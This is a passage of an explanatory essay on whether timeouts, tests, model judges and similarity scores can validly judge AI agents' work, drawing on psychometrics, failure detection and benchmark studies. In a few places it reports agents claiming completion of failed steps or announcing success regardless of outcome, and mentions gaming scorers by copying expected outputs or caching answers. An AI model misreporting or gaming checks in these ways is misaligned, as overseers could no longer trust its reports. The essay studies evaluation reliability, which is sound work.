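# Measured and Judged Quantities: When an Automated Check Can Decide Whether an AI Agent's Work Is Good

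## Checks, verdicts and what a measurement can establish

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, for example to run commands, edit files or write to a database. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, including everything the agent did and everything it left behind. Developers start many runs, both to compare agents on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) and to get work done. They can read only a small share of the results, so they rely on checks for the rest. A *check* is an automatic procedure that observes something about a run and returns a value, such as a number of seconds or a list of failed tests.

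Most checks measure something other than what their users want to know. A clock can show that forty minutes have passed, and a program can find that an answer shares most of its words with a reference answer, but someone still has to decide whether the agent is stuck or the answer is right. Users therefore need to know when such a check may pass or fail a piece of work on its own, and when it should only prompt a closer look.

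Other fields faced this problem earlier. Psychologists have argued for decades about what one can conclude from an intelligence test score. Software engineers use the term *test oracle* for whatever determines whether a program ran correctly, and *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) applies the term to agents. A benchmark has an oracle because its makers specified in advance what state the database should be in after a correct run. A deployed service usually has none, since nobody specifies the right outcome of a customer's request before the customer makes it. Such services often use a *model judge*, a language model that reads the record of a run and returns a pass or a fail.

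### Four records of one bug fix

Suppose a billing program treats every month as 30 days long, so its January totals leave out the 31st. A developer gives a coding agent the source code and a description of the fault, and asks for a fix. When the agent stops, the system around it has kept four records.

| Record | What the check observes | What people want to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Running time: 14 minutes | The time between start and stop on one machine | The agent made progress and did not get stuck |
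| Size of the change: 38 lines | The number of lines that differ between the old and new code | The fix is complete and no larger than it has to be |
| Tests: 212 of 212 pass | The program's behaviour on the inputs that the tests contain | The program now computes the right totals |
| Final message: the bug is fixed | The text that the agent produced | The agent finished the task |

In each row the conclusion goes beyond the observation. A slow server can make a run take longer even when the agent works well. The right fix may take a single line, and a 38-line change may include an unrelated edit. If every test of the monthly totals uses April, those tests passed before the fix too, so their passing now doesn't show that January is right. An agent can write the sentence in the final message whether or not the bug is gone.

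A check's *measured quantity*, M, is what the check observes. The *judged quantity*, J, is the property of the work that the decision is about. When M differs from J and someone uses it in J's place, M is a *proxy* for J. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955) give an example in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. An experimenter may record how long an animal has gone without food and call that its hunger. But a theorist who uses "hunger" to mean a need of the tissues will not accept the hours as equivalent because, among other things, they leave out how much energy the animal has spent in the meantime.

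A *verdict* is a pass or fail that people or systems act on without anyone looking further. A *signal* is a result used only to decide where to look further. The same test run can be either. If the company's system puts the agent's change into the product as soon as all 212 tests pass, the pass is a verdict. If a colleague reads the change first and uses the test results to choose which parts to read most closely, the results are a signal. Cronbach and Meehl made much the same distinction for psychological tests. They wrote that until there is evidence for a test, its user has no justification for basing "terminal decisions" on it, and the test is at best a source of suggestions for other evidence to confirm.

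In practice, people easily come to treat a signal as a verdict without deciding to. The essay *What Would Make This Fail?* describes a linter its author wrote, a program that scans a text for faults of style and prints CLEAN when it finds none. The linter printed CLEAN for one document, but a second reviewer, a language model that read the text through, then found an arithmetic error of a few thousand dollars. The linter had worked correctly, since it didn't check arithmetic. The author had taken "the style is fine" to mean "the document is fine", and admits that without the second reviewer the error would have gone unnoticed. Such mistakes are to be expected, because people install automatic checks largely in order to stop looking.

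### False passes and false fails

A check that returns a pass or a fail can go wrong in two ways.

| | The check passes the run | The check fails the run |
|---|---|---|
| The work has the judged property | Correct pass | False fail |
| The work lacks the judged property | False pass | Correct fail |

The *false pass rate* is the share of bad runs that pass, and the *false fail rate* is the share of good runs that fail. Suppose the agent attempts 100 bug fixes, of which 60 are good and 40 are bad. A check passes 54 of the good ones and 10 of the bad ones. The check's false fail rate is 6/60, or 10%, and its false pass rate is 10/40, or 25%.

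The share of passes that are wrong depends on how much of the submitted work is bad, as well as on the check's two error rates. It is easy to mistake the false pass rate for this share. In the example, the check issued 64 passes, and 10 of them, about 16%, went to bad work. If a weaker agent produced only 20 good fixes in 100 and both error rates stayed the same, the check would pass 18 good fixes and 20 bad ones, so more than half of its passes would be wrong.

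Filling in the table requires knowing which work is good. That knowledge normally comes from *reference labels*, which are careful verdicts on a sample of runs, usually made by people, against which the check is compared. Reference labels are also measurements, and they can be poor. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a researcher who compares a test for rigidity of character with psychiatrists' ratings of the same patients. One psychiatrist rated an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient had leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. If the test disagrees with that rating, the test is not obviously at fault.

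Sometimes a check becomes more trusted than the standard that first justified it. People trusted thermometers at first because the readings roughly agreed with how hot things felt. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch (samples of one material melt at nearly the same reading), and today nobody would correct a thermometer by touch.

### Three relations between M and J

How M relates to J determines which of the two errors a check can make. The possible relations are identity, one-way implication and association.

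*Identity* means that M is J. If the developer wants to know whether the change is under 200 lines, a line count measures exactly that. The decision requires no inference from the result, and both error rates are zero as long as the check works correctly (for example, it counts blank lines if the limit includes them).

*One-way implication* means that M follows from J, or J from M, without the converse holding. Suppose that a task asks for a report in a file with a certain name. If the agent has done the task, the file exists. Hence if the file does not exist, the agent has not done the task, and a fail is conclusive. A pass is not, because the file may be empty or its contents wrong. In symbols:

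J ⇒ M, and therefore not-M ⇒ not-J.

A check of this kind has a false fail rate of zero, while its false pass rate can lie anywhere up to 100%.

The implication can also run from M to J. Suppose the task is a question with a known answer, and the check compares the agent's answer with the known one character by character. If the known answer is right, a match proves that the agent's answer is right, but a mismatch proves little, since "4 July" and "July 4" are the same date. This is a familiar fault in benchmarks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes a list of requirements for benchmark builders, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, one of which is that string matching should allow for different expressions with the same meaning.

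A failed check is conclusive proof of a bad run only if the check itself ran properly. A program that looks for the report in the wrong folder, or a second before the agent saves it, will find no file even if the agent did the work correctly. A check whose failures are conclusive can also miss bad runs. If it fails a run only when there is no output at all, it never fails good work, but it passes every bad run in which the agent wrote something.

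*Association* means only that M and J tend to go together. The judged property is more common among runs that pass than among runs that fail:

P(J | pass) > P(J | fail).

Neither result is conclusive, and both error rates can be above zero. The strength of the association depends on the runs used to estimate it. Among small bug fixes, a run of more than an hour may nearly always mean that the agent is stuck. But when an agent is converting a large program from one language to another, the first hour may be only the start of a normal run. A time limit tuned on the bug fixes would then stop mostly healthy runs if applied to the conversions, even though the clock would still be accurate.

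These relations hold between a check and a question, so whether a check is good depends on the question. The line count can stand in all of them at once, each for a different question. It is exact for "is this change under 200 lines?" It is one-way for "has the agent fixed the fault in this code?", because if the fault lies in the code, a count of zero means there is no fix, while any other count leaves the question open. It is weakly associated at best with "is the work finished?", because a finished change may have 2 lines and an unfinished one 900.

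A check can settle one question and leave a closely related one open, which is easy to overlook even when looking for it. *What Would Make This Fail?* describes some cases as ones where the check covers the whole of the work, so that a pass "really is a verdict". Its examples include an invoice matched against a purchase order and a form that nobody can submit until every field has an entry. The match settles whether the two documents agree, but whether the company should pay also depends on whether the goods arrived. The form check settles whether every field has an entry, but the entries may all be false.

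### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how far a check gives the same result when someone repeats it on the same run. *Validity* is how far its result reflects the property it is meant to judge. A check can be reliable without being valid. Counting the lines of the billing fix gives 38 every time, but that doesn't show whether the totals for January are correct. Inconsistent results, however, do prove that at least one is wrong. If a check passes a finished run at noon and fails the same run at one o'clock, both results can't be right, because the work did not change in between.

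Im's study covers 2,160 episodes from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customers' requests for an airline and a shop. A model judge read each episode twice and returned the same verdict in 98.2% of cases. It agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, in only 56.2%. This disagreement alone does not show which was wrong, because the judge reads the conversation and the scoring checks the database. Im therefore had two people independently label 120 episodes. They confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed data against the company's policy, for instance by cancelling a reservation it should have left alone. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on how much material it received, so it was consistently wrong on at least this kind of failure.

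Like agreement between a judge's repeated readings, agreement between several judges does not show that their scores are valid. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) considers benchmarks in which a language model plays the customer. If the simulated customers behave unlike real ones, a panel of judges may still agree perfectly on the scores, but the scores will not carry over to real customers. Cronbach and Meehl had gone further and warned that high consistency among the parts of a test may lower its validity. In the billing program's test suite, for example, ten tests that all use April will agree with one another perfectly. Replacing five of them with tests of January and February will make the results agree less often but cover more of what the developer wants to know.

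The psychological literature has no single answer to what makes a check valid. Two of its disputes matter here. One is about whether validity belongs to a test or to the conclusions people draw from it, and the other is about whether a correlation is enough to make a test valid.

Cronbach and Meehl wrote for cases in which no wholly adequate criterion exists. An employer who wants a test to predict workers' output can wait and compare the scores with the output, but nobody can do that for proneness to anxiety. They called such a postulated attribute a *construct*, and held that its meaning comes from a *nomological network*, the system of laws that connect it with other constructs and with observable things. To validate a test is to derive predictions from the network and see whether the scores match them. In their illustration, a supposed test of anxiety correlates .45 with fraternity brothers'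 ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The last two results matter as much as the first two, because they make it fairly safe to reject the idea that the test measures academic ambition. A check meant to detect stuck agents could be tested in a similar way. The runs it flags should repeat the same commands more often than other runs and should seldom succeed when given more time, and the check should not simply flag the largest tasks.

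Cronbach and Meehl wrote that, on this view, one validates "only a principle for making inferences", never the test itself. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) went further and defined validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it. The consequences of using the test count as part of that evidence. Messick also named two ways a measure can miss its target, both useful for assessing checks on agents. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the measure covers too little, as when tests of a billing program check only April. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that something besides the target affects the score. It can make a task too hard, as when a test rejects a sound fix because it requires error-message wording that the developer never specified. It can also make a task too easy,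 as when the agent can copy the expected totals from a file.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, rejected most of this as too complicated. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A thermometer meets the condition because a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand. They therefore argue that researchers should study how the attribute affects the score, not how it relates to other attributes. Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (posted online in 2017), gives the reasons at greater length. One is that nearly everything correlates with nearly everything else to some extent, so if correlation were enough, every test would be valid for every attribute. Another is that the networks in psychology are too loose to single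 out one attribute. If all we know about intelligence is that it correlates positively with general knowledge and negatively with criminal behaviour, many other traits fit the description equally well.

The causal account helps with agents because it separates measurement from prediction that happens to work. Suppose hard tasks lead agents both to write longer changes and to make more mistakes. A line count will then predict errors, but it doesn't measure them, because the difficulty of the task, not the errors, makes the changes long. If a new agent writes long changes out of habit, the line count will stop predicting errors. The account also rules out some final messages as measurements of success. If an agent announces success at the end of every run, its message doesn't depend on whether it succeeded.

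The causal account of validity does not settle which checks may decide whether an agent's work is good, and its proponents did not intend it to. A stuck agent does not finish, so being stuck makes a run longer. Elapsed time therefore arguably meets the causal condition for measuring whether an agent is stuck, even though slow servers and large tasks also lengthen runs. Borsboom accepts this kind of result. He holds that validity concerns only whether one is measuring the right attribute and is not a matter of degree, and he leaves how well one measures it to the technical literature on precision and error. Someone deciding whether to stop a run needs to know both whether a check measures the right attribute and how well it does so. The everyday sense of validity, in which a check can reflect a property more or less well, is therefore more convenient for work on agents. The causal question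 is still useful for testing whether an observed association is likely to last.

### Outcome validity, task validity and the strict rule

Research on agents has its own pair of terms, which Zhu and colleagues define in their checklist. *Outcome validity* holds when an evaluation gives a positive result if and only if the agent accomplished the task. *Task validity* holds when an agent can accomplish the task if and only if it has the capability that the benchmark targets. Together they form a chain:

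capability ⇔ task success ⇔ positive result.

Either link can fail, and their audit found flaws in the right-hand one in seven of ten popular benchmarks. SWE-bench-Verified, for example, asks agents to repair reported faults in real software and counts a repair as successful when it passes a set of tests, but an incorrect repair can pass them too. The left-hand link fails in τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark that Im used. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the agent should recognise this and decline. An agent that returns nothing also leaves the ticket unchanged, and the benchmark counts that as a success. This fault matters to someone who wants to know whether the agent understands ticket rules, but not to someone who only wants to know whether this one ticket is still as it should be.

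Outcome validity means that M and J agree in every case, so both error rates are zero. This is much stronger than an association, but M and J are still different properties. Suppose that in some project every change that passed the tests has so far been correct, and every correct change has passed. The next change could still pass without being correct, or be correct and fail. Outcome validity is defined over all possible runs, but the evidence comes only from runs that someone has examined.

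A strict rule for the use of checks can now take the following form.

*Only a check that measures the judged quantity may issue a verdict. Every other check may issue only a signal.*

For the billing program, the rule allows elapsed time to be used to end a run that has exceeded a fixed time budget, because the budget is itself a limit on elapsed time, but not to conclude that the agent is stuck. The line count can be grounds for rejecting a change as too long, but not as incomplete. The tests can establish that the program behaves as specified on the inputs they contain, and the final message can establish that the agent has reported success. Even together, these four measurements don't establish whether the totals are right for every month.

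The rule means something only if someone defines J before choosing the check. Otherwise anyone can satisfy it by declaring that "done" means "the tests pass". Borsboom describes the same move in the theory of mental tests. If intelligence is defined as a person's average score on a given IQ test, that test measures intelligence perfectly, but every other test also perfectly measures whatever its own average score defines. The developer who reported the fault wanted correct bills, and that determines the judged quantity regardless of what the test suite contains.

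Taken literally, the rule also forbids some inferences that are certain. Suppose the task was to write a report and the file does not exist. The check measures whether the file exists, while the judged quantity is whether the agent did the task. Because these differ, the rule does not allow the check to fail the run, even though no run without the file can have succeeded. One solution is to split the judged quantity into the task's requirements. The file's existence is one requirement, and the check measures it exactly. A run that misses any requirement has failed, so the check can now fail a run with no file. Passing checks can establish that a run succeeded only if the requirements they measure make up the whole task.

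## Timeouts: elapsed time used to judge progress or ability

A timeout is a limit, T, on how long a run, or one operation within it, may take. The system around the agent starts a clock, and if the run has not ended when the clock reaches T, the system usually stops it and records an error. That error establishes that the run lasted longer than T on one machine on one day. People read it in at least four ways:

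- The process has died. The program that runs the agent has crashed, and no result will ever come.
- The agent is stuck. The program is still running, but the agent is repeating itself or waiting for something that will not happen.
- The task is beyond the agent, which would fail however long it had.
- The run has used up its time budget.

A timeout shows only that a run has used up its time budget. Any conclusion that the program has died, the agent is stuck or the agent lacks the ability is an inference, and each calls for a different response, such as restarting the program, interrupting the agent or choosing a stronger one. A run that delivers a result in time had not died, but a run that goes past T may only be slow. Time is even weaker evidence about ability, because an agent that cannot do a task may submit a wrong answer after two minutes, long before the limit.

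### Why a slow process can look dead

Distributed systems, in which separate computers cooperate by exchanging messages, have long faced the problem of telling whether a silent computer has failed. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson studied processes that have to agree on one of two values, such as whether to keep or discard a database transaction. They assumed nothing about how fast the processes run or how long messages take, and they gave the processes no synchronised clocks and no way to detect a death. A process therefore cannot tell whether another has died or is only running very slowly. They proved that no protocol can guarantee agreement under these conditions if even one process may die without notice. The proof shows that, from a state in which both values are still possible, some order of message deliveries keeps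 both possible forever, even though every message eventually arrives.

The theorem doesn't show that timeouts are useless in practice, because it concerns agreement and its model assumes that a slow process can't be told from a dead one. Fischer and colleagues concluded that the field needed models with more realistic assumptions about timing. Real computers and networks have usual speeds, so a long silence is evidence of a crash. It would be proof only if someone could guarantee a maximum delay, and nobody can do that for an agent that calls a language model over the internet.

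In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg accepted that a detector will make mistakes and asked which mistakes a system can tolerate. In their scheme, each process keeps a list of the processes it suspects have crashed, and can add or remove names at any time. *Completeness* requires the detector to eventually suspect every crashed process. *Accuracy* limits its suspicions of live processes, which is necessary because a detector that permanently suspects every process is complete but useless.

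Most failure detectors use timeouts. Each process regularly sends the others a message, called a *heartbeat*, to show that it is alive. If process p waits too long for a heartbeat from process q, it adds q to its list of suspected processes. If the heartbeat arrives after all, p takes q off the list and allows it more time in future. Chandra and Toueg proved that processes can reach agreement even with a detector that errs infinitely often, provided that a majority of the processes stay alive, every crashed process is eventually suspected permanently, and at least one live process is never suspected after some point.

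This works because the protocol treats a suspicion as a hint. A suspected process keeps taking part, so a mistake can delay the agreement but cannot make it wrong. Isis, a toolkit of the same period, forced any suspected process to crash. This hid the detector's mistakes from programs that used Isis, but each mistake killed a working process. Isis therefore needed timeouts close to the worst possible delay, whereas Chandra and Toueg could set theirs close to the average.

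A system that kills an agent's run when the timer expires works the way Isis did. No run in its records will have succeeded after timing out, and nobody can learn from those records how many of the killed runs would have succeeded with more time.

An ordinary timeout also discards information about how strong the suspicion is. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, distinguish monitoring (collecting the arrival times of heartbeats), interpretation (deciding whether to suspect a process) and action. A timeout merges monitoring with interpretation. An *accrual* detector only monitors, and it outputs a level of suspicion that rises as the silence goes on. Their detector compares the current silence with the gaps between recent heartbeats:

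φ = −log₁₀ P(a gap lasts longer than the current silence).

If one gap in a hundred lasts longer than the present silence, φ is 2. If future gaps resemble past ones, a program that acts when φ reaches 1 should wrongly suspect a live process in about 10% of gaps, at 2 in about 1%, and at 3 in about 0.1%. The chance that a particular suspect is alive also depends on how common crashes are, just as the share of passes that are wrong depends on how much of the work is bad.

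The program that receives the suspicion level decides what to do with it. Hayashibara and colleagues give the example of a master process that hands out jobs to workers. At a low level the master stops sending a worker new jobs, at a moderate level it gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others, and at a high level it removes the worker. Minor, reversible actions need less evidence than drastic ones. Défago, Urbán and colleagues (2004) show in *On Accrual Failure Detectors* that even the time since the last heartbeat can serve as the level. They compare detecting a crash to knowing something, and suspecting a crash to believing it.

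Hayashibara and colleagues tested their detector on a week of heartbeats sent from Switzerland to Japan, nearly six million at about ten per second. Neither computer failed, but the network lost messages in bursts, the longest of which lasted about two minutes. With any shorter timeout, a detector would have marked a working computer as dead. Raising the threshold for φ reduced such mistakes, but a real crash would have taken longer to detect.

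Missing heartbeats reveal a crash, but a stuck agent has usually not crashed. If it keeps retrying the same failing command, the program running it can continue sending heartbeats for days.

### Runs that the limit cut short

The following invented numbers show how a time limit affects an estimate of ability. An agent makes 100 runs. With unlimited time, 70 would succeed, but 20 of those would need more than 30 minutes. The other 30 would fail, and 20 of those would still be running at 30 minutes.

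| | Ended within 30 minutes | Still running at 30 minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would succeed with unlimited time | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Would fail however long it ran | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A 30-minute limit stops 40 runs. Concluding that the agent was incapable is wrong for 20 of them, which would have succeeded with more time. As a check on whether a run would ever succeed, the limit has a false fail rate of 20/70, or 29%.

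Statisticians call such observations *censored*. In a clinical trial, researchers may know only that a patient was still alive when the study ended after five years. They record a survival time of at least five years, rather than counting the patient as having died on the last day or dropping the patient from the data. With agents, both shortcuts give a wrong estimate of ability. Counting the 40 stopped runs as failures gives a success rate of 50%, and leaving them out gives 50/60, or 83%, when the true rate is 70%. The records alone show only that the rate is between 50%, if none of the stopped runs would have succeeded, and 90%, if all of them would have. They do give an exact rate for success within 30 minutes, which is 50%.

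Letting a random sample of the 40 continue would narrow the range. If 10 of them continued and 5 succeeded, the best estimate would be 70%, with a wide margin of error. Statistical methods for censored data can also combine runs that had different time limits. These methods usually assume that the limits were unrelated to how the runs would have ended, so they would give misleading results if an operator had stopped the runs that looked hopeless.

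How much censoring matters depends on how many runs reach the limit. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models chains of programming tasks, with two to four hours for each step. Only 12% of the failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. For six of the models, the median failed step used between 24% and 37% of its time. Two others, Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro, ran out of time more often, in 39% and 24% of their failed steps. When the same model passed a step in one attempt and failed it in another, the two sessions lasted about as long as each other (the median ratio was 1.05), so duration would have been nearly useless for telling good work from bad. Zeng and colleagues add that these runs cannot show whether more time would help, because the failing agents seldom used up the time they had.

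### Ending normally and being right

A run that ends by itself may still have failed, just as one that times out may have been on its way to success. In 52% of the failed steps in that study, the agent reported that the step was complete without naming any failing check or missing requirement.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, measured the two properties separately when comparing *harnesses*, the software that passes a model's requests to its tools and returns the results. Their Valid Completion Rate is the share of runs that end normally and leave something the benchmark can score, correct or not. They ran one model, Kimi K2.7, 400 times with each of four harnesses on ClawMark, a benchmark of multi-day workflows. The results for three of the harnesses show how much the two properties can differ.

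| Harness | Runs that ended normally | Mean score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 100% | 11.96 |
| OpenCode | 88% | 70.36 |
| DeepAgents | 53.25% | 58.65 |

Codex CLI scored lowest of the three systems, but it would have ranked first if every normal ending had counted as a success. About 17 of DeepAgents' 58.65 points came from runs that had not completed validly. Discarding the output of interrupted runs may therefore lose useful work, and accepting every run that ends normally will let through a good deal of bad work.

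### When a limit changes what a benchmark measures

Systems can also limit resources other than time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment with memory and processor limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Each run takes place in a *container*, an isolated environment with its own share of the machine's resources, and each task has a recommended share. Anthropic's engineers had set that share as both the guaranteed amount and the maximum, so a brief spike in memory use could kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded. As many as 6% of their tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, and their scores did not match the official leaderboard, whose provider let containers temporarily exceed their share.

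The engineers then ran the benchmark under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the limit had no effect.

| Change of setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From the strict limit to three times as much | Fell from 5.8% to 2.1% (p < 0.001) | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
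| From three times as much to no limit | Fell from 2.1% to 0.5% | Rose by almost 4 points |
| From the strict limit to no limit | Fell from 5.8% to 0.5% | Rose by 6 points (p < 0.01) |

Raising the limit to as much as three times the recommended amount saved many runs from being killed, but most of those runs still failed because the agents weren't on the way to a correct solution. Over this range, counting killed runs as failures did little to distort the overall score, unlike in the invented example, where half of the stopped runs would have succeeded. Counting a killed run as a failure could still be wrong for any single run.

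Beyond that point, raising the limit reduced infrastructure errors by only 1.6 points but increased success by almost 4, so more than half of the gain must have come from runs that the tighter setting had not recorded as killed. Anthropic attributes the gain to approaches that work only with generous resources, such as installing large libraries or running test suites that need a lot of memory. In the task bn-fit-modify, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some AI models begin by installing the usual Python libraries for data analysis. This works with generous limits, but with tight ones the memory runs out during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models program the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and stay within the limit.

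Under a tight memory limit, the task tests efficient use of memory as well as skill with Bayesian networks. Anthropic considers both worth testing, but a single score does not show which one a model lacked. For someone measuring only the statistical skill, the memory limit's effect on scores is what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each, and raising the memory to five times the baseline increased the score by 1.54 points. The effect was in the same direction for several of Anthropic's own models, but Anthropic did not rigorously test other companies' models. It advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the agents had matching resources.

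Anthropic varied memory and processor limits in this experiment but did not test time limits, which it mentions only in passing as something that begins to matter in certain configurations. A time limit may well work in a similar way, by penalising agents that choose slow but sound approaches, but nothing in the experiment suggests that this effect would start at three times the usual duration.

Later in 2026, Terminal-Bench's maintainers applied the same method to time. For version 4.0, they ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processor power than they expected agents to need, and then chose settings that would not affect the final scores. Every task now has a limit of eight hours, which the maintainers report frontier models never or rarely reach. The exception was Sonnet 5, which sometimes ran out of time and sometimes exceeded the permitted output length, so its score still partly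 reflects the limits. It used 21.6 billion tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

The benchmark's version numbers now show which old results remain usable. If the first number changes, the tasks, tools or resources have changed, and everyone must run their agents again. If the second changes, only the scoring has changed, and regrading the saved runs is enough. Old results remain valid if only the third changes. A new time limit changes the first number because regrading can't show what an agent would have done after the old limit stopped it.

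### Telling a stuck agent from a slow one

People waiting for an agent's work do not want to wait eight hours to learn that the agent is stuck. Systems therefore monitor other signs, but each can make a working agent look stuck or a stuck agent look as if it is working.

| Sign that the agent is stuck | A working agent shows it when | A stuck agent does not show it when |
|---|---|---|
| No new messages | A long command produces no output | The agent keeps sending the same message |
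| The log of the session has stopped growing | Nothing writes to the log during a long command | The agent keeps logging the same failed attempt |
| The processor is idle | The agent is waiting for a reply from a remote model | The agent is caught in a loop of computation |
| The system's record no longer lists the agent as working | The record is out of date | The last command never returned, so its entry is still open |

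*SAM's Journal*, which a bot named SAM keeps about an open-source project for managing agents, describes a failure of the simplest method. The project's web page treated an agent as idle after 30 seconds without a message. Agents sent no messages during long installations or test runs, so the page hid the notice that the agent was working and the button for cancelling the run. After the fix, the page checked the session's recorded state on the server when the timer expired, instead of assuming the agent was idle, and restarted the timer if the agent was still working. One bot's journal is not enough to establish how common such faults are, but any timer that relies on messages alone can fail in this way.

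Bernstein's *ProgressWatch*, part of a tool that runs coding agents, checks whether a session's log is growing. By default, it reports a stall after 120 seconds without growth and recommends killing the agent after 300. A stall report leaves time to check whether the agent is stuck, but following the recommendation to kill it could end a healthy agent's session during, for example, a six-minute compilation that writes nothing to the log. *ProgressWatch* also treats a missing log file as one that isn't growing, so a wrong file path could make a working agent look stuck.

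In *When gtimeout Doesn't*, kody-w used processor time to help distinguish slow agents from stuck ones. The system launched batches of eight agents with a limit of 90 minutes each. In 4 of 28 batches, the timer failed to stop agents that had passed the limit, apparently because its signal did not reach the right process. A separate check every ten minutes found six such agents. Five were using no processor time, and kody-w killed them. The sixth was 37 minutes over the limit but still computing, and kody-w let it finish. An idle processor alone would have been weak evidence that an agent was stuck, because an agent waiting for a remote model also uses almost no processor time. After 90 minutes, though, a dead connection was much more likely. The case also shows that a run can exceed its limit without a timeout error.

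Sometimes the waiting process itself causes the timeout. The *Runbook* from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes this happening in its runner, the program that sends requests to a model and reads the replies. When a runner has too little processor time or memory, it cannot read replies fast enough, and its own timer expires on each request. Meanwhile the gateway, the server that passes requests to the models, logs the same requests as completed normally. In one large evaluation, about a quarter of some 297,000 requests failed. There were 73,455 timeouts at the runner and only 37 failures from provider rate limits. Three times, the fault went unnoticed for about ten hours. Every timeout also led to a retry, which added to the load on the overloaded runner.

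METR tells its engineers to check first how often the system throttles the runner's CPU, then to sort the errors by type, check the memory and compare the gateway's log. The runner's errors alone could have made the models or their providers look slow. If the gateway is healthy, the remedy is to give the runner more CPU or memory, but if the gateway is failing too, the cause lies outside the runner. The steps don't include lengthening the timeout, which would have left the runner just as short of resources.

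### Decisions that elapsed time can settle

Some decisions are about time itself. If a customer needs a report by noon, a report that arrives at one o'clock is late, however good it is. A timer can check this, provided it measures the customer's whole wait and not just the time the agent spent computing.

Speed can also be the purpose of the work. In one group of tasks set by Zeng and colleagues, the agent has to make a software library faster without changing what it computes. A step passes only if the outputs are correct and the speed-up exceeds that of a reference solution. Elapsed time is part of the judged quantity here, but it has to be measured while the function is doing the actual computation. While trying to cheat an early version of their own scoring, the researchers wrote a cache that returned stored answers for repeated inputs. It made one encryption function appear 194 times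 faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. They now change the inputs on every timed call, so the function has to compute each answer.

A time limit can also end a run just to save money. In the invented example, half of the 40 runs still going at 30 minutes would eventually succeed, but they might take all day, so a team could reasonably stop all 40 and spend the money on new attempts. It should record the stopped runs as "not finished", a third outcome besides pass and fail. Each record should include the time limit, the machine's resources and the state of the work when the run stopped, so that someone can later resume the run or score what the agent had produced.

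## Similarity scores: resemblance to a reference used to judge correctness

Unlike a timer, a similarity score depends on what the agent produced. A program compares the agent's answer or code with a *reference*, an answer already accepted as correct, and returns a number for how alike the two are. The measured quantity is resemblance, but the judged quantity is usually correctness. The score can therefore be high for a wrong answer that looks much like the reference, or low for a correct answer that looks nothing like it.

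### What the scores compute

*Exact matching* passes an answer only if it is identical to the reference. *Substring matching* passes any answer that contains the reference. *Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, so "cat" and "cart" are at distance 1.

BLEU, which researchers introduced in 2002 to grade machine translation, counts shared *n-grams*, or runs of n consecutive tokens. In prose a token is roughly a word, and in code it is a name, a number or a symbol. For each n from 1 to 4, pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, where each n-gram counts no more often than it occurs there. The score is

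BLEU = BP · exp(¼ (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄)).

The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a *brevity penalty*, BP. If the candidate has c tokens and the reference has r, then BP = 1 when c > r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. Without the penalty, a candidate could score well with only a short fragment of the answer that is likely to match the reference.

BLEU treats code as a string of words. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, proposed a weighted average of four parts:

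CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · BLEU with weighted keywords + γ · syntax match + δ · data-flow match.

The second part gives keywords such as "return" five times the weight of other tokens. The syntax match is the share of the reference's grammatical structures that the candidate also contains, regardless of names. The data-flow match does the same for links that record where each variable gets its value. Ren and colleagues show why the data-flow match is needed with a function that computes a mean but returns the wrong variable. It scores 95.47 out of 100 on BLEU and 100 on syntax, and only the data flow differs.

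Another approach uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar uses tend to get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + … + uₖvₖ) / (√(u₁² + … + uₖ²) · √(v₁² + … + vₖ²)).

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. The survey *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering* (2025) describes CodeBERTScore, a widely used metric that applies cosine similarity to representations from a model trained on code.

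### A wrong copy and a right rewrite

Suppose the billing program needs a function that returns the largest bill in a list. Function A is the reference, function B is a copy of A with one comparison reversed, and function C solves the problem in another way.

```
# A: reference
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best

# B: one operator reversed
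def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
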